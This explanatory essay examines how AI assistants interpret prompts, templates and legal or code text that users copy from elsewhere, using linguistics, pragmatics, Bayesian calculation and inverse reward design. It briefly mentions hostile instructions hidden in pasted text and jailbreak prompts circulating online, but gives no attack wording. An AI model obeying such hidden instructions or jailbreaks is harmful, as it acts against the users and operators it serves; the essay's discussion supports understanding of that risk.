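# Copied prompts, code and legal text in instructions to AI assistants: telling what the user meant from what the source's author meant

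## What it means to instruct an assistant in someone else's words

People often instruct AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly in words they did not write. They paste in a prompt from a website, a snippet of code from a forum or a clause from a standard contract, and add a few words. Copied wording is the part of an instruction that the user took from another source, and the user's own wording is the part they composed for the present request. The source author is whoever first wrote the copied wording, for a purpose of their own. The assistant has to work out which of the copied lines the user wants it to follow, often with little evidence in the message itself.

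An invented example shows the difficulty. A baker wants a page for her bakery's website. She finds an article template on a marketing blog and pastes it into an assistant:

> Write a 2,000-word article about [TOPIC]. Use seven headings. Add a list of common questions with answers. Write in the tone of an expert.

Suppose someone at a bakery pastes in a copied prompt that asks for 2,000 words and seven headings, and types underneath it "for our website, about our new rye bread". A marketing consultant wrote the prompt for clients who sold software and wanted pages long enough to rank well in web searches. The length and the headings come from those clients' needs, and only the last eight words come from the bakery.

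### Where the words sit

A template is a reusable text with fixed parts and placeholders, which are blanks to fill in. [TOPIC] is a placeholder that the baker left unfilled, writing the topic underneath instead. Templates are common. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Hicke and Tomlinson traced 39 percent of one large collection of chatbot conversations to 774 templates, though much of that traffic looks automated.

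Software developers use templates too. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) classifies the contents of 2,163 templates from open-source applications built on language models. In one, the developer casts the model as a music recommender, asks for songs that suit {user_requirement}, and requires the answer in JSON, a strict data format that other programs can read. The person using the application types something like "light music for bedtime", and the software inserts those words into the blank. The most common components were the task, its background, the output format, and constraints, which are limits on the answer such as a length, a format, a tone or a prohibition. According to Mao and colleagues, developers specify formats and constraints partly to make the output predictable enough for other software to process. An exact figure in a template may therefore be there because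 some program required it. The baker's template has the same kinds of parts, with one task and four constraints, but no program processes the output.

The assistant also receives text besides the template. A conversation often begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the whole conversation. The company that runs the service usually writes the system prompt, and the user may never see it. The user message comes after. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls an application builder's instructions "developer" messages.) Either the system prompt or the user message can contain a template. A developer may have copied a whole system prompt, just as the baker copied her article template.

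Makers of assistants rank instructions largely by the message they arrive in. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, an instruction in unquoted plain text has the authority of the message that contains it, and developers outrank users. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns pasted text. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. The marketing consultant is none of these, and the consultant's lines have the baker's full authority because they are in her message.

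### Who is speaking

In his essay "Footing", in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divides the everyday notion of "the speaker" into three roles. The animator is the body or "talking machine" that utters the words. The author chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words express, someone "committed to what the words say". Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, points out that Goffman's idea of footing came to cover a bewildering range of things, but takes this three-way split to be its core. The split is also the part of the idea that bears on copied wording.

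Listeners normally assume that one person fills all three roles. Goffman found this assumption so natural that he kept using "speaker" in that sense himself. He also listed exceptions, such as people reading aloud from scripts that express opinions they do not hold, or reading out other people's depositions. In simultaneous translation, the interpreter utters the words, the person giving the speech is committed to them, and a third person may have written the speech.

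The baker's message separates the roles in a similar way. She is the animator of the whole message, in the loose sense that she sent it, but she is the author of only eight words, for which she is plainly also the principal. The principal for "use seven headings" was once the consultant, acting on behalf of clients the baker has never met. The assistant needs to know whether the baker has since taken on that commitment herself, but the line looks the same either way.

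Speech usually makes it clearer whose words are being used. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann repeats something her husband Don said. Ann animates the phrase, Don is its author, and she holds him accountable for it while taking her own stance towards what he did. Her listeners can follow this because she presents the words as his. The pasted template has no "he said". Goffman noted that nothing in the syntax of an utterance requires the person uttering it and the person it speaks for to be the same. He also noted that people commonly hear a bare command such as "Shut the window" as the current wish of whoever utters it. "Use seven headings" is such a command, so an assistant that takes it for the baker's wish is making the same assumption listeners commonly make.

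The problem is worse with pasted text than with Goffman's script reader, who has to pronounce every line. Pasting takes a couple of keystrokes, and the user may not have read the text at all.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word "principals" differently from Goffman. Its principals are the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. The baker is a principal in that sense throughout the conversation, but in Goffman's sense she is the principal only of the lines she stands behind. Goffman's sense is the useful one for copied wording because the principal can change from line to line.

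### Wanting, not minding, not having noticed

A user endorses a constraint if they actually want the assistant to follow it. Copying a line is weak evidence of endorsement, because users with at least three different attitudes could paste the same line.

The baker may want the line. Perhaps she went through several templates and chose this one for its expert tone, because customers keep asking her about gluten and sourdough and she would like the page to sound knowledgeable. Or she may not mind the line, and would be as happy with five headings as with seven. Or she may have been looking for the place to enter her topic and not noticed the 2,000 words.

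The baker endorses the line only if she wants it. If she merely doesn't mind the headings, the assistant may use seven but has no particular reason to, and it no longer has permission if seven headings would break a short page into fragments. The case is harder if she didn't notice the line, because not noticing isn't a preference. She might approve of the line or reject it if she saw it, and her not noticing it doesn't make either more likely. An assistant that treats unread lines as rejected is therefore guessing just as much as one that treats them as orders.

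A user can hold all three attitudes within a single paste, so knowing whether the user wrote a line doesn't settle whether they meant it. Users can fully endorse a line they copied, and they can misstate their own wishes, as in OpenAI's example of a user who forgets a "not". Copying matters because it makes the words a less reliable guide to what the user wants, and it may do so for one line but not the next.

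Trust in the template as a whole complicates this. Suppose the baker didn't read it closely but picked it because a professional had written it, and she wants whatever a professional would ask for. That is a real wish, and it includes lines she has never read. But she wants a good page, so her trust covers the 2,000 words only if that length makes a good page about a loaf of bread. If the figure served the consultant's search rankings and does nothing for the bakery, it is an incidental detail, a precise feature of copied wording that is irrelevant to the user's purpose, even if she trusts the consultant.

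### Instruction or material

People also paste text that they want the assistant to work on. If the baker had pasted the same template, unchanged, and typed "is this any good?", the assistant should have commented on its four constraints. An assistant that replied with 2,000 words about rye would have misunderstood her.

By default, OpenAI gives no authority to text in quotation marks or data formats, file attachments, or tool output, and treats any instructions inside them as information. Similarly, when a user shares an email that contains instructions, Anthropic says Claude should take their presence into account but not simply carry them out. Users can give such text authority explicitly, for instance by asking the assistant to follow an attached style guide, or implicitly. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS file,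 one of the rule files that give coding agents standing instructions. These rules also guard against hostile instructions that an attacker has hidden in pasted text. That problem differs from the baker's, because the consultant meant her no harm and did not know she existed.

The baker was right not to put the template in quotation marks, because she wanted it to work as an instruction. OpenAI asks its models to infer where untrusted pasted text begins and ends, even when it is unmarked, and to treat it as if the user had quoted it, because it may contain "malicious or accidental instructions". The word "accidental" comes close to the baker's case. But if the assistant treated her whole template as a quotation, it would ignore "write an article" along with the seven headings. Even after deciding that the pasted text is an instruction, the assistant still has to work out which of its lines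 she wants.

### When another AI system wrote the prompt

The source's author does not have to be a person. The baker could have asked one chatbot for "a good prompt for an article about bread" and pasted the result into another. This is also copied wording, since she did not compose it, but the chatbot produced it at her request and for her purpose, so it is more likely to fit than the blog template. However, the consultant had a reason for asking for 2,000 words, whereas a chatbot may include a figure that reflects nobody's need, merely because prompts of that kind usually contain one.

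*PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for online mental health peer support, offers an analogy for how users regard prompts that an AI system supplied. Participants who drafted a reply themselves and then revised it with the system described the process as a collaboration. When they only edited the system's draft, several felt more like proofreaders than authors. One felt that the reply was not their own, however good it was, because they had not written it. The finding applies only loosely to prompts, since sounding like oneself surely matters more in messages to people seeking support. Still, it suggests that a user who drafted a prompt and had an AI system polish it is more likely to regard the words as their own than one who accepted a finished prompt whole.

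In some systems, no person writes or relays the instructions. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which one instance of Claude, the orchestrator, divides up a job and sends instructions to other instances, its subagents. The orchestrator acts as operator or user for each subagent. In Goffman's terms, it is both animator and author of the instructions, while the principal is the person on whose behalf it sends them, who may never read them.

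### Two opposite errors

Literal execution means carrying out every line as written without asking whether the user wants it. The assistant then typically follows instructions that nobody in the conversation wants followed. When it follows the consultant's instructions exactly, the baker gets 2,000 words under seven headings, including a history of rye cultivation, and her customers have to scroll through it to find out whether the loaf has seeds in it.

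Or the assistant can discard lines that the user deliberately adopted. It concludes that the template is boilerplate, standard text that people reuse with little change, and writes 150 cheerful words about a new loaf. The result lacks the expert tone that made the baker choose this template over the others. It also omits the list of questions, where she had hoped to deal with allergens for good.

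Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the content changed. Both mistakes are easier to make when users copy wording instead of choosing their own. The copied text may be more exact than what the user wants, and an assistant that notices the copying can use it as an excuse to ignore the parts it finds inconvenient.

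One of OpenAI's examples shows both errors. A shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the assistant to use them for style but to ignore anything that would affect substance. The customer has asked for a thank-you at the end of every reply and for any shipping discount they request. When the customer then asks for free shipping, OpenAI treats both granting it and refusing it without a thank-you as violations. That assistant had an easier task because the developer had told it in advance which kind of preference to follow, whereas the eight words the baker typed don't mention length, headings, questions or tone.

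## How much of what users send is copied

Nobody has measured how much of what people send to AI assistants is copied. Researchers have instead counted repeated texts, mostly in public chat logs and public code. Those counts can overestimate copying, because a program can send its author's own words a hundred thousand times. They can also underestimate it, because a search may not find a match for a copied prompt that someone has edited.

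### Repeated texts in WildChat

Most of the evidence about chat comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI systems, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Users didn't need an account. The first version holds about a million conversations and ends at the start of May 2024. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

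Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates in the later version, and 39 percent of its conversations used one of them. They called a conversation templated if it was one of at least 100 that began with the same 500 characters. Conversations that used the ten most common templates made up more than 15 percent of the collection.

The most common template appears in 200,698 conversations and sets up a playful chatbot called Zexy for a group chat about the game Blockman Go. Others in the top ten have the model translate recipe data into French or decide whether a text is a job description. Nine of the ten occur in intense bursts after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this traffic as "API-like", meaning it resembles a program's requests more than a person's conversation, and they excluded everything after that month from their main analysis.

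Whoever built Zexy presumably chose the instructions once, and a program then attached them to every request. The 200,698 conversations may therefore reflect one developer's decision. If that developer wrote the instructions for Zexy, they were not copied from another source.

The exception in the top ten is a template that asks for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. It accounts for 145,547 conversations, or 4.55 percent of the collection, and also appears outside the late bursts. That would fit many people pasting a shared text by hand, although a program left running for a year would produce much the same pattern.

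In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used the earlier version of WildChat to train a model that imitates users. They noticed that many conversations were near-duplicates, often a template with small changes to the input. Removing these reduced the English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336, or by about 20 percent. One template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. It was probably the Midjourney template, because only that template and Zexy are as common in the later version, and Zexy's burst came after data collection for the earlier version had ended.

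Without that one template, the near-duplicates come to about 13,000 conversations, less than 3 percent of the English total. Naous and colleagues examined only the most frequent patterns by hand, so they will have left rarer templates in. Still, their 20 percent figure mostly reflects the popularity of a single text rather than widespread copying.

WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations on WildChat and 5.1 percent on Copilot. For creative writing, the figures were 21.6 and 3.5 percent. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. This could mean more copying by hand or less, because experienced users may know where to find templates but may also be better at writing their own prompts. It probably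 means more automated traffic, because a free service without accounts is convenient for anyone running a program on it.

### Website chatbots and application code

Chatbots on ordinary websites provide better evidence that people adopt someone else's instructions. A site's owner can add one by installing a plugin and giving it a system prompt. Security researchers collected system prompts from such chatbots and compared them with the templates that one plugin's developer offers its customers. Of these prompts, 76 percent contained over 80 percent of a known template, and 31 percent were exact copies. Owners who changed something mostly gave the bot a name, added details about the organisation, told it to ask for contact details or adjusted its tone.

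Here each copy probably does reflect a choice by the person running the site. But these are standing instructions that an owner sets up once, so the figures can't be applied to everyday chat messages. The owners could also find the templates in the plugin's documentation or dashboard, whereas the baker had to find hers on a blog. The figures may be too low, because the researchers compared the prompts with only one developer's templates and would have missed text copied from anywhere else.

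Developers repeat prompts in application code, as they repeat lines in rule files. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 85,209 prompts from Python files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 57,640 of the texts were different, so about a third of the prompts were repeats.

Of the 8,169 texts that occur more than once, 64 percent occur exactly twice. Many of those pairs could come from one developer using the same prompt in two files. That explanation is much less plausible for the most common text, which occurs 580 times. That text is an instruction to answer in detail from a supplied context, and to use a fixed phrase if the answer isn't there. Basmov and colleagues leave the reasons for reuse to later research.

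### Edited copies

Among the website chatbots, a search for exact copies would have found the 31 percent but missed the other 45 percent, which is more than half of the reuse the researchers detected.

Hicke and Tomlinson's rule would also miss the baker. Her template is only about 140 characters, so the first 500 characters of her conversation would include her own eight words about rye bread, which nobody else is likely to have typed. If she had replaced [TOPIC] as the consultant intended, her text would have differed from other people's within the first line. A thousand small businesses could send that template, each with its own product in the blank, and the rule would count none of them. The rule works best on long texts with the variable part at the end, which is how programmers often arrange them.

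Hicke and Tomlinson think their rule probably misses some automated use. When they removed all the templated conversations, the late bursts shrank by more than half, but an abnormal number of conversations remained. The 39 percent therefore overstates copying by people, because much of it is automated, but it also leaves out an unknown number of real copies.

It is unclear how often people edit what they copy. In an experiment reported in *Promptile* (2026), a tool suggested fragments of earlier prompts for reuse, and fifteen of the sixteen participants changed at least one fragment. But the tool was designed for assembling and adjusting prompts, and someone in a hurry who copies a template from a blog may change less. Looser matching would catch more edited copies, but it would also catch ordinary instructions, such as "use seven headings", that people had written independently.

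### Pasted and typed text

Chat software could in principle record which parts of a message the user pasted, but no published study appears to have used such records to measure the pasted share of ordinary chat messages. WildChat has no labels for pasted text and no record of the clipboard, as Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*

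Panthi and colleagues searched WildChat-4.8M and another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, for messages that seem to combine a pasted text with the user's own request. They found 20,348 candidates. Two people checked a random sample of 100, and one accepted 94 while the other accepted 93. The results show that there are many such messages, across many kinds of task. They can't be used to estimate how common such messages are, because the researchers had already screened the collections for them. The researchers were also mainly interested in text that users want edited, such as an email or a piece of code. The baker's template is different because she pasted it as an instruction.

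Since September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has marked long pastes in its VS Code chat box so that the model can tell them from typed text. It marks any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks, so the baker's short paragraph would not be marked. Even a complete record of pasting would not show exactly what was copied, because people sometimes paste their own wording from a notes app or retype a prompt from a conference slide.

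*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged every use of the clipboard as people in a laboratory moved between a task page and a chat page. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot usually copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times, and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the study, frequent pasting is interpreted as a sign that people were accepting the chatbot's answers without much scrutiny. If people treat prompts from the web in the same way, many will send lines they have barely read, but the experiment didn't test that.

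Surveys suggest that deliberate reuse of prompts is fairly rare, at least among programmers. In *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), a survey of software professionals, 11 percent said they reused prompts regularly and 46 percent said they never did. These figures are hard to interpret. Some respondents may have counted reusing their own prompts, in which case fewer than 11 percent regularly reuse other people's. But someone who pastes a different template every week might truthfully say that they never reuse one.

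Figures from prompt libraries measure how many prompts are available. AIPRM, a community where people share prompts, reports over two million users and more than 5,400 prompts, according to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026). The number of users doesn't show how many prompts they send or whether they came back after the first visit. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found that 8.7 percent of repositories contained over 90 percent of the prompts it collected. There seem to be no 2026 figures on how often people use prompts from any library.

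### Repeated, but wanted

Some repeated wording is the user's own. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations and reused them for new tasks. One user added "simple words only" and a word limit to both a question about customer service and a request for a story. A search for repeated text might well flag those constraints, but the user seems to have chosen them each time.

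Zhu and colleagues also found that different users did not drift towards the same phrasings. That makes the number of senders informative. If one person sends a text a hundred times, it may easily be their own, but if a hundred people send the same long text, they probably got it from somewhere. Counts of conversations blur the two cases. Zhao and colleagues counted both uses and users for several prompts that circulate online as ways around a chatbot's restrictions, and the prompt with the most uses was not the one with the most users. (They had to treat each internet address as a user, which is only roughly right.)

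Those prompts also show that people can copy a request word for word and fully mean it. Someone who looks for a way around a chatbot's restrictions, finds one and pastes it in has made their purpose fairly clear, even if they wouldn't defend every sentence of it.

About 96 percent of the system prompts from the website chatbots tell the bot to turn away questions that are unrelated to its task or that its documents don't cover. Every template from the plugin's developer includes such an instruction, which no doubt helps explain why it is so common. But a shop owner also has good reason to want it, since the shop gains nothing from a bot that helps strangers with their homework. Two of the templates also tell the bot to say exactly "Hmm, I am not sure." when it has no answer. Most owners who copied that line probably wanted the bot to admit when it didn't know something, and few are likely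 to have cared whether it said "Hmm".

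## Why exact words normally reveal exact wishes, and why copying weakens the inference

If a shop owner had thought up "Hmm, I am not sure." himself, the bot would have good reason to say "Hmm", because few people specify a filler word unless they want it. Listeners make inferences like this all the time, and they are usually right, because people rarely make the effort to be exact without a reason. Pasting a line doesn't take that effort, so its exact words are weaker evidence of what the user wants.

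### What listeners assume

The standard account of this inference comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice describes conversation as normally a cooperative effort in which people expect one another to follow certain maxims. They should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and be truthful, relevant, brief and orderly. In Grice's comparison, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

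When a speaker seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an explanation in which the speaker is still cooperating. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. Readers wonder why the reviewer didn't just write "sang" and conclude that the performance was dreadful. If the baker had typed "use seven headings" herself, the assistant could similarly reason that she presumably cares about the number, because leaving it out would have been easier.

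Grice wasn't sure that he needed a maxim against giving too much information, since doing so might merely waste time. But he noted that it can also mislead, because hearers may think the excess has some particular point. He also allowed that a speaker's "volubility may be undesigned". In his example, someone asked whether a thing is true replies that it is certainly true and lists the evidence. A listener who thinks the extra detail was deliberate may take it as a hint that the matter is controversial, while one who thinks it wasn't may only wonder whether the speaker is as certain as he claims. The baker's extra detail is undesigned, at least on her part, but the assistant can't tell that from the text.

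### Round numbers and exact ones

Even typed numbers vary in how exactly people mean them. If someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock and she arrived fifteen seconds after three, the statement is strictly false, but complaining would be unreasonable. *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn, 1999) proposes that context gives an expression a "halo" of alternatives that differ from its literal meaning only in ways that don't matter. For "three o'clock", the halo might contain times a few seconds either side. Words such as "exactly" shrink the halo, and so can the purpose of the conversation. In a laboratory where one wakeful subject would ruin the experiment, "the subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions.

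When a user copies wording, the user's purpose may differ from that of the person who wrote it. A page of 1,200 words might have been useless to the consultant's clients but adequate for the baker. If the template had asked for "exactly 2,000 words", "exactly" would have shown how strict the consultant needed to be, but the baker might still not have cared about the length.

Lauer objects in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* that Lasersohn didn't discuss the pragmatics of loose talk at all. Krifka offers an explanation for numbers in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, based on what else the speaker could have said. He begins with a road sign near Zurich airport that gives the distance to a stop sign as 103 metres. Visitors find it ridiculously precise, though nobody would remark on a sign with 100 on it.

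A listener takes "thirty-eight" as exact because a speaker who meant it loosely could have said "forty", which is shorter. "Forty" can be read exactly or loosely, but the loose reading covers more possible values. In Krifka's example, where every whole number up to 100 is equally likely, the loose reading has a probability of 0.08 against 0.01 for the exact one, so the listener favours it. Familiarity matters as well as brevity. "Forty-five minutes" sounds more approximate than "forty minutes" because three quarters of an hour is a more familiar unit. Context can override the preference for a loose reading, as when someone offers a car for a thousand euros and won't accept less.

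On Krifka's account, "2,000 words" would normally be approximate even if the baker had typed it herself, so an assistant that wrote 1,900 would have done what she asked. Katzir and Ariel, in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, dispute that round numbers are approximate by default. On either view, "seven headings" sounds more exact, because people tend to count small quantities and estimate large ones. It may therefore look like the most deliberate number in her message, although she chose neither number.

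Krifka assumes that the speaker was free to say "forty" and would have found it easier. For someone who pastes a template, the exact figure is easier because it is already there, and being vague takes work. If the baker would be happy with "a few headings", she has to find the line and edit it to say so.

In any case, AI assistants may not interpret numbers as people do. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people interpret exaggeration and round versus exact numbers, and found striking differences.

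### The inference as a calculation

The Rational Speech Act model expresses Grice's reasoning in probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic form, which has three layers. Let *m* be a possible meaning and *u* an utterance:

> Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) × T(u, m)
>
> Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(m | u) − C(u)))
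>
> Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S₁(u | m)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(m) is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke, and T(u, m) is 1 if the utterance is literally true of that meaning and 0 if it isn't. The literal listener rules out meanings that don't fit the words. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the right meaning, and avoids those with a high penalty C(u), such as long ones. The pragmatic listener infers the meaning by considering how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words for each possible meaning.

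Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". There are four cookies, and Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from none to four. Taken literally, "some" fits one, two, three or four, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.25. With α set to 1 and no penalty for the effort of saying either word, a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would say "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. The pragmatic listener therefore lowers the probability that Alex ate all four from 0.25 to about 0.06.

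The same calculation works for instructions if *m* is a wish and T records whether the instruction fits it. A user with no particular number of headings in mind will rarely type "seven", because they would have to think of a number and would gain nothing by it. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) presents a computational model of how people understand numbers used non-literally, as in "That watch costs 10,000 dollars".

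The parameter α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best wording. *Colors in Context* (2017) explains that the more reliable the speaker is, the more the listener reads into any departure from the best wording. If α is zero, the speaker picks words at random, so the listener learns nothing from them.

People seem to adjust for unreliable speakers. Listeners who hear an adjective such as "big" tend to look early at an object that has a smaller counterpart in view, because they assume the speaker used the word to tell the two apart. Grodner and Sedivy, in *The effect of speaker-specific information on pragmatic inferences*, found that listeners stop relying on this contrast when a speaker consistently doesn't use adjectives that way. In a later experiment, reported in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, listeners adjusted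 even when nobody had told them anything about the speaker. But they needed enough exposure to the speaker's habits, according to *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, and an assistant may have only one message to go on.

S₁ describes a person choosing words to convey her own meaning, but the baker pasted a line that the consultant wrote. Scontras and colleagues describe the pragmatic listener as reasoning about the process that generated the utterance, and that process is different for copied wording. Still, neither the baker nor the consultant is a random speaker, and the consultant picked 2,000 for good reason.

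### How a copied line survives

Suppose a template contains a certain line and the user pastes the whole text. If she wants the line, she leaves it in. If she doesn't want it, it stays unless she notices and deletes it. Call the probability that she does so *d*. The assistant then sees the line with a probability of 1 if she wants it and 1 − d if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule:

> odds that she wants the line, having seen it = odds beforehand × 1 / (1 − d)

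If she never deletes anything, d is 0, the multiplier is 1, and the assistant learns nothing about her wishes from the line's presence. If she deletes half of the lines she doesn't want, the odds double.

The numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose that one in five people who ask for a page about a new loaf want about 2,000 words, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 30 percent of people who want that length write such a line themselves, and 1 percent of people who don't want it do so. If the assistant knows that the baker wrote the line, it multiplies the odds by 30, which gives 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. If she copied the line and d is 0.1, it multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22.

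| What the assistant knows about the line | Odds multiplied by | Probability that she wants 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| It has not seen the line | 1 | 0.20 |
| She wrote it herself | 30 | 0.88 |
| She copied it, d = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| She copied it, d = 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| She copied it, d = 0.9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Even chance that she wrote or copied it, d = 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.26 |

A copied line would be as informative as a typed one here only if the user deleted about 29 of every 30 lines she didn't want.

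The last row is below 0.55, the midpoint between 0.88 and 0.22, because the even chance in that row is the assistant's estimate before it takes the line itself into account. People rarely write such a line themselves, whereas the template always contains it, so seeing the line raises the chance of copying to about 93 percent. If the assistant had already considered the line and still thought the chances were even, 0.55 would be correct. The result also depends on what she might have copied. If only 30 percent of the templates she could have used contained such a line, the result would be 0.35.

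The multiplier is never less than 1, so finding a line left in the prompt never makes it less likely that the user wanted it. A copied line leaves the assistant close to its original estimate, which may be high. If 80 percent of shop owners want their bot to turn away unrelated questions and d is 0.1, there is a 0.82 probability that an owner who pasted that instruction wants it. An assistant that discarded the line because it was copied would usually be wrong.

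Deletions reveal much more about what the user wants, if the assistant can recognise the template. A user who removes "Add a list of common questions with answers" has almost certainly decided against the list.

### When unwanted lines get deleted

To delete an unwanted line, the user has to notice it and think it worth removing. Several things plausibly affect one or both steps, though the effects described here are mostly inferred by reasoning rather than measured.

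Length probably matters most. The baker could read her four constraints in ten seconds. Few people read a three-page prompt with the same care, and a line in the middle of the second page is likely to stay in whether they want it or not. So d can differ between lines of the same pasted text.

Someone who pastes an English template and reads English slowly may look only for the place to put the topic. Even if they read a line, they may not see it as unnecessary. *L2 tolerance of pragmatic violations of informativeness* found that second-language speakers were more tolerant of descriptions with too much information than of ones with too little, at least when the description had to pick out one of several things. The participants were judging descriptions, so the result is only a hint about how people edit prompts.

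Expertise can make copied words either stronger or weaker evidence of what the user wants. An experienced web editor would notice that 2,000 words is long for a product page, while the baker may assume that the consultant knew best. But an expert who has used the template fifty times may no longer read it, or may leave a bad line in because the assistant usually works around it.

Edits to neighbouring lines are more informative. If the baker had changed "seven headings" to "four headings", she would almost certainly have seen the request for 2,000 words just before it. If that raised d for that line from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability that she wants the length would rise from 0.22 to 0.38. Filling in a blank is weaker evidence, because a user can do that without reading anything else. The baker didn't even fill in [TOPIC], which suggests a low d for the whole template.

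A user who merely doesn't mind a line has no reason to delete it, however carefully she reads. In the formula, she is one of the people who don't want the line, and for people like her d stays close to zero. When a careful reader leaves a line in, the assistant can therefore be fairly confident that she doesn't object to it, but less confident that she wants it.

### What choosing a template shows

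The baker did choose this template, a choice the formula leaves out. People who want a web article are far more likely to pick an article template than people who want a poem or a tax calculation, so her choice is strong evidence that she wants an article. It is weak evidence about how many headings she wants, because a baker who wants seven and a baker who wants three would probably both have picked it.

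We can add this to the formula by multiplying the odds by a second ratio, which is how likely she was to pick this template if she wanted the line, divided by how likely she was to pick it if she didn't. The calculation for 2,000 words assumed this ratio was 1, but it might be higher for the expert tone. Suppose there was a 50% chance that she wanted that tone, and she was twice as likely to choose this template if she did. With d at 0.1, the probability that she wants it is then 0.69.

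The ratio depends on the alternatives she considered, much as Krifka's argument depends on "forty" being available. If she compared three templates that differed only in tone, her choice is evidence of the tone she wanted, but not the length. If every template on the blog asked for 2,000 words, she couldn't have expressed a preference about length by choosing among them. If she took the first search result, the template may not reflect the tone she wanted either.

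She also usually confirms the purpose in her own words, but not the details. "For our website, about our new rye bread" fits an article and would make no sense under a template for tax calculations. But it would fit equally well under a template with three headings, so it doesn't show how many headings she wants.

### Reading an objective in its original setting

Robotics researchers have studied a related problem, in which a person writes an objective for one setting and a machine pursues it in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour, with lawns and dirt paths in mind. Her rule has no sensible score for lava, so a robot that encounters lava and simply maximises the score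 may drive straight into it.

Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written rule as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in the setting she wrote it for. They assume that designers tend to write rules that work well in the setting they have in mind:

> P(written rule | true objective, original setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average value, by Alice's true objective, of what the robot might do if it followed the written rule in the original setting. β measures how good a designer she is. The robot infers from the rule which objectives could have led her to write it. The original setting had no lava, so a rule that penalised lava and a rule that ignored it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't tell which she meant, and if it plans cautiously it avoids the lava. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than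 robots that followed the rule literally, even when the designer had forgotten that lava might exist.

The consultant's 2,000 words can be read the same way. For pages meant to rank well in web searches, "write 2,000 words" and "write enough to rank well" might have led to the same article. They call for different articles when the page is for people reading on their phones in a bakery. An assistant that considers the original setting has a reason to doubt the figure that the words alone wouldn't give it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare the designer of a reward to the speaker in models of conversation.

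But Alice wrote the rule and also wants the result, so in Goffman's terms she is both author and principal. If the assistant applied the method perfectly to the baker's template, it would learn what the consultant wanted for the software clients. It would still have to decide whether the baker wants the same thing. She might, if she wants people searching for rye bread to find her page.

The method also needs information that the assistant may lack. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot has to know the setting, the rules the designer could have chosen, and how a robot would behave under each. The assistant sees only a paragraph of text, so it has to guess that the author wrote for software companies.

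*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a later method that lets designers write a separate rule for each setting, then combines the rules as evidence about one objective. A user who assembles a prompt from two blogs also gives the assistant a collection of separately written instructions, but the two bloggers may have wanted incompatible things.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a simple model of designers' mistakes that assumes, among other things, that the mistakes are independent. Copying produces correlated mistakes, since everyone who pastes the consultant's template gets the same 2,000 words.

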